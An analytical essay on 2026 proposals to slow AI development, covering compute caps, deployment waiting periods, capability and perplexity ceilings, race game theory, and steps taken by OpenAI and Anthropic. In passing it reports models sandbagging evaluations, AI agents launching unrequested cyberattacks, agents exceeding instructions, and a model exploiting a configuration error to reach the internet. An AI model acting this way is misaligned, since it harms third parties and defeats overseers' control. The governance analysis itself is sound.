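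The formula also goes wrong at low multipliers. Lifland and colleagues infer that progress at Anthropic is currently about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If m is roughly 1.7, the formula gives 1.2 after a three-month wait. If m starts at 1.3, the formula gives 0.9, but the multiplier can't fall below 1 because human researchers can always work without the AI. The multiplier covers only algorithmic research, so a company that keeps adding chips will slow down by less than the formula suggests. A 14-day wait doesn't delay a company that would have spent two weeks testing its model anyway.

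The AI Futures Project suggested a longer wait of about nine months, which would leave 35% of the multiplier at a doubling time of six months. A freeze goes further by permanently barring companies from using models above a set capability level for AI research. Both measures would also delay when AI becomes capable enough to sabotage the research or give the next model its own goals. With a nine-month wait, the public would probably be able to use each model before the company's own researchers could, giving other people some time to react.

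To enforce the rule, somebody has to decide whether a model is helping with AI research. Writing code for a training run obviously counts, but a company may also want its best model to test for dangerous behaviour or monitor other models. Allowing this would probably let some capabilities research pass as safety work, but forbidding it would force safety researchers to use older models too. The AI Futures Project would prefer exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

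### Capability ceilings and what to measure

A capability ceiling limits how capable AI systems can be but lets developers choose the inputs. The delay lasts as long as the people in charge of the ceiling want, so there is no modelled delay to compare with those of the other measures. In *AI 2040*, the governments hold the ceiling at expert level for about five years. A ceiling depends on a measure of capability that developers cannot easily get around.

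One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. A company that wanted to stay under a ceiling could train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could catch this by training the models on AI research tasks to bring out their real abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained for deliberate underperformance. The project would also keep some of the tests secret.

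In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure called perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from training a very good predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other methods mostly make use of the intelligence this training produces. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

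Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt a series of common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Perplexity is practical for this because it gives a continuous score, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once models get everything right. It is also measured before the model is trained to act as an assistant.

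Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of material from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone who sets a limit has to allow for changes like this. If OpenAI had agreed to stop at a loss 0.1 below its current level, it would reach the limit in four and a half years at the old rate but in less than eight months at the new one.

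Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he found three problems with using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

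Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much the first problem matters. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure the result would carry over to them, especially since a cap would make every developer look harder for other improvements. That would weaken the cap further, which is Kaplan's third problem.

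Limits on computing power face the same difficulty. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the growth in capabilities in recent years. As evidence, he discloses that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. If a government had capped training at 10²⁶ operations to hold back the most capable models, it would have missed several of them. It might also have thought the cap was working, because outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power the models took to train.

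This evidence counts more against caps on individual training runs than against caps on research. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because people find better algorithms by running experiments. A 10²⁶ limit on training would have left Anthropic free to run as many experiments as it liked, whereas Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would have limited the experiments.

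A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* argues in favour of perplexity that it reflects gains in how efficiently computing power is used, which a count of operations misses. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from these gains. It seems sensible to use several measures together, because a company gaming one of them would at least have to explain why the others disagreed. Pachocki's own proposal mentions other measurements.

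### Limits tied to assessed risk

The aim of slowing down is to reduce risk, so a regulator could limit the risk directly. In August, the AI Futures Project described how this might work. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company causes a catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a maximum. The regulator would not prohibit any particular input. A company close to the maximum might keep a model out of its own research, run more monitors, or switch to a less efficient design that people can understand better.

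In the AI Futures Project's example, getting from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts takes a year and a half at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The rule aims to lower that chance to 40%. With three leading companies, this limits each one to a risk of about 1% a month. The AI Futures Project admits this is an enormous risk. Aviation rules, by comparison, allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

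A monthly limit on risk can reward companies for getting through the dangerous period quickly. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, their combined risk reaches about 42% after 18 months. If the limit slows them down so that the same progress takes 30 months, the combined risk is about 60%. To avoid this, a regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as development slowed, or limit the total risk over the whole period instead.

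In August the AI Futures Project called risk limits its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that they would take longer to prepare and would be easy to do badly. Nobody can check a risk estimate of 1% the way an auditor can check a record of what each chip did. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. By December Lifland was arguing against using risk limits for now. He preferred caps on research computing power to Amodei's suggestion of blocking models whose safety doesn't keep pace with their capabilities.

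The think tank IFP suggests a simpler version in which the government decides in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous and how much of each to allow. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have an incentive to move chips and staff into serving customers, developing new applications or making research automation safer. Nothing would be lost if the danger never appeared. The length of the delay depends on where the thresholds are and how strong the incentive is, and a company near a threshold would have a strong reason to dispute what counts as automated research.

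### When a slowdown is worth most

A month of delay is more useful at some stages of AI development than at others. The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra month late in the intelligence explosion, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems can do much of the safety research. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also argues that time is more useful during takeoff, because safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Governments, which tend to regulate after something has happened, would also have time to draft rules and put them into effect.

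The measures add time at different stages. According to the AI Futures Project, capping research at a fixed percentage of computing power adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, though the time would be more useful later. A waiting period adds little time at first and more as AI progress speeds up. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate the cap about as good as the waiting period or slightly better, but would ideally have both, because the cap works immediately and the waiting period helps more in the long run.

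Waiting for the ideal moment is risky too. A government that plans to slow AI down in a year may change its mind, or more dangerous systems may be built while it is still arguing about whether the moment has come. Auditors also need practice, which an early slowdown would give them. It would also give companies time to protect their models against theft, so it may even preserve more of the lead over China than racing ahead and losing the results to spies.

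Another worry is that an early slowdown only stores up progress for later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training leads to a burst of rapid progress only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A cap on the share of chips used for research would be easy to lift or evade suddenly. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company could more than quadruple its research computing power almost at once when the cap ended, by taking chips back from customers. Catching up would be harder, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and no number of chips can run a year of them in a week. A country that lifted a cap gradually would avoid most of the burst.

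In August the members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether to begin a sharp slowdown immediately. They agreed that a strong slowdown should begin at about the time AI fully automates coding, and that it would be good to try a moderate one immediately for practice. Their median dates for full automation of coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. They all now expect full automation of AI research in 2027, which leaves much less time before the stage they most want to lengthen. Lifland now recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international deal.

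If only the United States slows down, its lead over China limits how long it can delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, which would also leave it less to copy. The lead would last longer if the companies only slowed down, but any month of it used in early 2027 would not be available later, when AI is doing most of the research.

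## Whether rivals would choose to slow down

A country can slow down alone only until its rival catches up, so a longer slowdown needs the rival to slow down too. Skeptics usually argue that the rival wouldn't, because each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether AI development is one depends on how dangerous the two governments think racing is and how much they would mind losing.

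### The race game

Suppose countries A and B each choose to race or slow down. Each values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 20, a future they share at 60 and extinction at 0. A country that races alone builds superintelligence first, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Each government puts the risk of extinction at 20% if it wins and 30% if its rival wins, because it trusts its own engineers more. If both slow down, the risk is 10%.

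Racing alone is then worth 80% of 100, or 80. Slowing down while the rival races is worth 70% of 20, or 14. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 54, 54 | 14, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 14 | 47, 47 |

If B slows down, A gets 80 by racing and 54 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 47 by racing and 14 by slowing down. A races in both cases, and so does B, so each gets 47 instead of the 54 they would get if both slowed down.

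The result changes if racing is more dangerous. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself. With his risks and the same values as before, the table becomes:

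| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 54, 54 | 8, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 8 | 29, 29 |

Now neither country gains by breaking away from a mutual slowdown, because slowing down yields 54 and racing yields 50. But if B races, A still does better by racing (29) than by slowing down (8). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

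A stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, but it still takes a lot of trust. In the second table, A should slow down only if it thinks there is at least an 84% chance that B will too. Two governments that both want to slow down could therefore end up racing because neither is sure enough that the other will. If the risks were 70% and 75% instead of 50% and 60%, a 34% chance would be enough.

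The choice also depends on how hostile the governments are to each other. If each thought a future led by its rival was worth nothing, a shared future would be worth 50 and a mutual slowdown only 45, so racing alone would again be the better choice. With Carlsmith's risks, this happens when each government values a future led by its rival at less than about 11. An American president who thought Chinese dominance was nearly as bad as extinction would race even if racing had a 50% chance of killing everyone.

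Carlsmith also mentions a case where slowing down is the only sensible choice, because two rushed projects are more dangerous than one. With the values above, A would prefer to let B race alone only if the risk when both race exceeded about 87%, which seems unlikely.

Carlsmith also describes a case that is worse than a prisoner's dilemma. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever its rival does, and it won't want a deal because it sees nothing to gain from one. He argues that people shouldn't assume a prisoner's dilemma, partly because if two governments each expect the other to race, both will race, though he does not claim that the actual numbers favor restraint. He credits the argument to Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which mocks people who admit to being arrogant enough to think they might build a machine that remakes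 the world, but who would call it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people.

### An older model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster.

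A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of the n teams settles on the same level of safety:

safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, where a team that takes fewer safety precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In one case, no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, capability and safety precautions have equally large effects on who wins, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Two teams then each choose a safety level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity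 is half as strong, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn how capable they are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take less care over safety. This is an argument against laboratories publishing their progress, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement.

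When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A larger lead or a friendlier rival therefore lets the leader be more careful. The teams choose only how careful to be, so they can't agree to stop.

### The Frontrunner and the Laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) adapts this model to work out when two countries would pause. The Frontrunner leads the Laggard by a capability gap, Δ. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each country loses C if control of superintelligence is lost.

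The last variable, σ, stands for technological uncertainty. If both countries make the same choice, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. A country that races against a pausing rival improves its odds, by a factor of about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. If the two were level, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 82%.

A country prefers to join its rival's pause when C is greater than

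W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) / 0.15 − 1

with P now standing for that country's own chance of winning. A second formula gives the higher cost at which it would pause even if the rival raced. The table shows what the two formulas give in five cases.

| Situation | Joins a pause if C exceeds | Pauses alone if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal countries, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
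| Equal countries, smaller advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Frontrunner with a gap of 0.2 (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a gap of 0.2 (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, two equal countries race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this case Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the countries are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls Trust. Above 8.9 times, each country pauses whatever the other does.

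The last two rows are more surprising. When C is 2, equal countries could keep up a mutual pause, but with a gap of 0.2 the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard keeps racing, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. If the model is right, a bigger American lead makes it easier for the United States to slow down but harder to persuade China to do the same. The model measures the gap in abstract units, so it doesn't show how many months of lead would have this effect.

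Allowing C to exceed 1 mostly rescales the model of Armstrong and colleagues, although Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure. Dividing W by 1 + C gives the older model's enmity, and all the thresholds depend on that ratio. Greater dread of a catastrophe (a higher C) therefore affects a government's choice in the same way as less concern about a rival's victory (a lower W).

The model's assumptions favor pausing. Even when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no chance of catastrophe and no harm from the delay, so a "pause" in the model amounts to perfectly safe development. In the formulas, σ only determines how much luck decides the winner. It is described as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but somebody always does. The results also depend on the assumed 15% risk from racing. If governments thought the risk was 5%,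 equal countries would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 to join a pause.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Each country moves only once, both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and neither faces elections. The researchers expect that more players would make a pause harder.

They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order of the same year. This is weak evidence about the people who would decide. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a poll of Americans is a poor guide to what China's leaders fear. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

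### The lead as a budget

A country that is ahead in AI can give up some of its lead to proceed more cautiously, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness (2024), argues for racing at first on the grounds that every month of lead will matter for safety, and that only a healthy lead will give democracies a margin of error when superintelligence is close.

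A country with a six-month lead can delay its own progress by a total of six months before its rival catches up, whether it stops or only slows down. If it stops completely, the rival catches up after six months. If it continues at half the rival's speed, the rival takes twelve months to catch up, but in that time the leader makes only the progress it could have made in six. To delay longer without falling behind, the leader would have to slow the rival too.

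Current estimates of the American lead over China range from about three to seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best models that anyone can download and looked up when a public American model first reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

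These figures depend a lot on the measurement date. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in early November, and it grew only because a month passed. When the model launched in October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on one widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

General test scores may also make the lead look too small because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Some dangerous abilities also lag further behind than general scores do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a British and American cyber test of an earlier Kimi model in July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the model's overall score as 32.2%, against an average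 of 76.2% for the top American models.

The lead could grow if computing power becomes more important. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones.

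The delays people want vary even more than the estimates of the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. *AI 2040* keeps its ceiling on AI capabilities at expert level for about five years. The table shows how much of each delay a country could cover by using up its entire lead.

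| Lead | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 13% | 5% |
| 7 months | 58% | 29% | 12% |
| 14 months | 117% | 58% | 23% |
| 24 months | 200% | 100% | 40% |

The present lead is shorter than even the shortest of these delays. A lead at the top of Anthropic's range would be long enough for all the delay Amodei asks for, but the United States would end up level with China, which he does not want either.

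### Slowing down at home or by agreement

Amodei proposes slowing China down too. His plan starts with American companies accepting outside evaluators. Democratic countries would then limit the rate of progress together, and the last step would be to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls. If the controls delay China as much as caution delays the United States, the American lead stays the same. In November Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable," because in his view authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

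Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He recommends an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing, while the government tries to slow China down.

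Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment research would take. Export controls might just stretch the lead enough to cover a year or two of work, but no plausible lead would cover ten years.

In the race game's first table, if A pauses publicly, B does best by racing, which gets it 80 rather than 54. In the second, B does best by slowing down too. Lifland's opening move makes sense if China's leaders see their payoffs as close to those in the second table, and his fallback limits the damage if they don't. But in that table slowing down gets B only 54 rather than 50, so a small difference in how Beijing judges the danger could lead it to race instead.

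Some people reject even the domestic version. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning is important. That is correct in the first table, and would be no matter how cooperative the other side was. But Leavy's conclusion holds only if racing is fairly safe or a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

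Carlsmith argues that alignment research takes time, even though AI can do much of it, and that if developers don't have enough time before each new generation of AI, they will eventually build something that destroys humanity. He says that people who accept that time could run short and still oppose any slowdown are in effect planning to die if it does.

Even if everyone cooperates, however, a delay might lose lives that a safe superintelligence would have saved. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive now, has argued that a delay of more than a few years would rarely be worthwhile. On this view, whether to wait depends on how quickly the risk from superintelligence falls, however high it is at first.

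Suppose a year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points. Among eight billion people, that saves 160 million lives on average, which is more than the 60 million who die during that year. Bostrom, however, puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5%, assuming people have about 40 years left on average. By that figure, 200 million people would die during the delay and it wouldn't be worth it, but Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is much too high.

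Carlsmith also gives a lot of weight to future generations. For them, the relevant risk of waiting is that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization in the meantime. He puts this risk at about 0.1% a year, so a delay that lowers the risk from AI by even 0.2 percentage points a year would be worth it. He concludes that an ideal world would take at least a few extra years and perhaps many more. Like Alexander, he thinks a delay can last too long, and he criticizes campaigners who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before development restarts.

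The objection Carlsmith hears most is that serious restraint is too unlikely to be worth pursuing. He replies that political will could change drastically once AI starts to transform people's lives, and points to the size of the Allied effort in the Second World War. That effort shows governments can do enormous things when they feel threatened, but its aim was to defeat an enemy, and a slowdown would require rival governments to cooperate.

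He worries more about algorithms, which are much harder to monitor than chips. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He therefore expects an agreement based on chips to last a few years but perhaps not decades.

Another difficulty is deciding when to start again. Within one country, a company can show its secrets to a neutral regulator, which approves or rejects the next model. The United States and China have no neutral regulator between them, and any international body would probably employ people from both. The American government would expect anything it submitted to reach Beijing, where the information might speed up a secret Chinese project. Sharing all research openly, as in *AI 2040*, removes this problem, but the leading country has to give up its advantage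 in algorithms first.

Carlsmith mainly fears that restraint could concentrate power. An international regime strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might also have power that could be abused, especially if it merged all the research into one project or relied on one country's military dominance. He also thinks advocates of safety have been too reluctant to admit that a slowdown might help authoritarian governments get ahead. He is more optimistic about national regulation, because a regulator can oversee development without doing it, as aviation authorities do when they certify aircraft built by others.

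Still, Carlsmith supports building the means to slow down and thinks even a few years would help. He disagrees with people who would give up technical alignment research to campaign for a ban. The objections he takes seriously are mostly about how to run an agreement once governments want one, and they don't show that governments would refuse.

### How people have chosen in practice

Tabletop exercises give some evidence about how people choose. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams of players run governments and technology companies. In 2024 its organizers, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, reported on 43 games over four years. Races were destabilizing, but players repeatedly reached international agreements, which they then had trouble making hold. This fits Kokotajlo's experience of his own group's exercises.

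Players in these exercises do not always race to the end. But they know the game is about AI risk, many of them probably came because they already worry about it, and the organizers decide how dangerous the AI is. Players also have less to lose by giving up the lead than a president, who might lose an election. The exercises are therefore better evidence of which deals people think of under pressure than of how often real governments would accept them.

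The highest probability that any of Plan A's authors has given it is Kokotajlo's 18%, well below the 84% confidence that the second table requires. But the two figures measure different things, because a deal needs an American offer as well as Chinese acceptance. If there were a 20% chance that Washington made a serious offer and a 75% chance that Beijing accepted it, the chance of a deal would be only 15%. An American president needs to know how likely Beijing is to accept an offer, and the forecasts for the whole plan don't give that probability.

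Competitors have stopped in at least one clear case. In 1974 biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the new combinations might spread disease. Paul Berg had already postponed an experiment that could have produced bacteria carrying DNA from a tumor virus. That July he and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain kinds of experiments. As far as anyone knows, all laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous ones.

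The scientists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were competing for discoveries and prizes, yet they stopped without any inspectors. The leading researchers themselves asked everyone to stop at once, so nobody expected to fall far behind. The meeting at Asilomar also gave them a way to restart. Cases like this may be more common than they seem, because people easily forget technologies that were never built.

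But that pause was a much easier decision than pausing AI would be. It lasted about seven months and covered a small part of biology. Most of the researchers depended on public grants, which funders could withdraw, and almost no money was at stake, since Genentech, the company that did most to commercialize the technique, didn't exist until 1976. As far as the scientists knew, stopping also didn't threaten any country's security. The Soviet government, however, did see biology as a security matter. It ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 and secretly went on building a huge weapons program.

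## How the 2026 decisions compare with the scenarios

In 2026, AI companies began making decisions like those in these scenarios. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next one. *AI 2027* assumes that the people running a leading AI company might seriously consider slowing down with rivals close behind, which proved realistic. But the real companies made their decisions differently from the fictional committee and gave up much less.

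### The 2023 letter and the 2026 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk founded an AI company that year. OpenAI could have agreed without changing its plans much, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time.

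Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how alignment goes wrong. *AI 2027* relies on similar reasoning when it has four months of delay achieve so much.

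His argument works for alignment research but not for everything else people could have done with the time. In 2023, governments could have started learning how to track chips and inspect data centers, which didn't require capable models. A six-month pause probably wouldn't have led them to do it, since few officials took the danger seriously.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, which were still missing, but they don't ask for a slowdown itself. They explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

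The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. That could build the mutual confidence a stag hunt requires. But signing commits nobody to anything, and most signatories don't decide what their companies do.

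Objections came quickly. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of virtue signaling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, meaning that big companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Critics also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The signatories' point about competition is a fair reply where the slowdown is concerned, but it doesn't explain why companies should wait for Washington before building the tools. Schulman said he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily.

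### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei went further than the July statement and argued that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face.

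Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, as Amodei admitted. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

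Amodei's three-step plan begins with outside evaluators, who would get roughly the access an employee has. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The other two steps, joint limits among democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian ones, don't have to come after the first. Some cooperation between companies would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.

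Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting. Under his plan, companies keep training models and making technical progress, but take enough time to align each model and let outsiders confirm the work. He expects progress to still seem fast. In September, Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down by itself but makes later promises easier to check. A slowdown that nobody can verify would probably not last long among close competitors.

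On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a law and described what Anthropic had done. The law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also include the 60-to-90-day waiting period. Its last part would slow capabilities more generally. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers to block new models that lack matching safeguards, because that approach rewards companies for making their technology safer.

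The outline would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and obeying the federal law wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points, though he criticizes much else about Anthropic. These provisions are some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company trying to protect itself would more likely want a single weak federal law and immunity for anyone who followed it.

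Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because of authoritarian states and partly because, he argues, AI has great benefits and can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That is a real condition, but nobody outside the company could enforce it, and it would apply only if its managers concluded that the project they have spent years on cannot be done safely.

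### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI halted development of its models in July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public and before Amodei wrote his first essay. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and was moving resources to safety.

The second halt came in September. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the halt instead to a research model that used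 a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI promised to restart only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day halt, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That would mean the halt had begun several days before the company announced it. News of the restart came more than three weeks later, so for most of October the public had little way of knowing whether one of the leading companies was training its best models.

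Anthropic took three measures that are easy to confuse. It held back the general release of some new models because its systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough yet. It also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. Finally, it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Some news reports confused the first and third measures and described a six-week delay to a release.

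*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the pretraining delay. He called six weeks very substantial given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and wrote that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the nearest American competitor is three months behind, six weeks is half of Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic would lose that much only if the rest of its research stopped too. That research continues, which is why Lifland's modeled delay was only two or three days.

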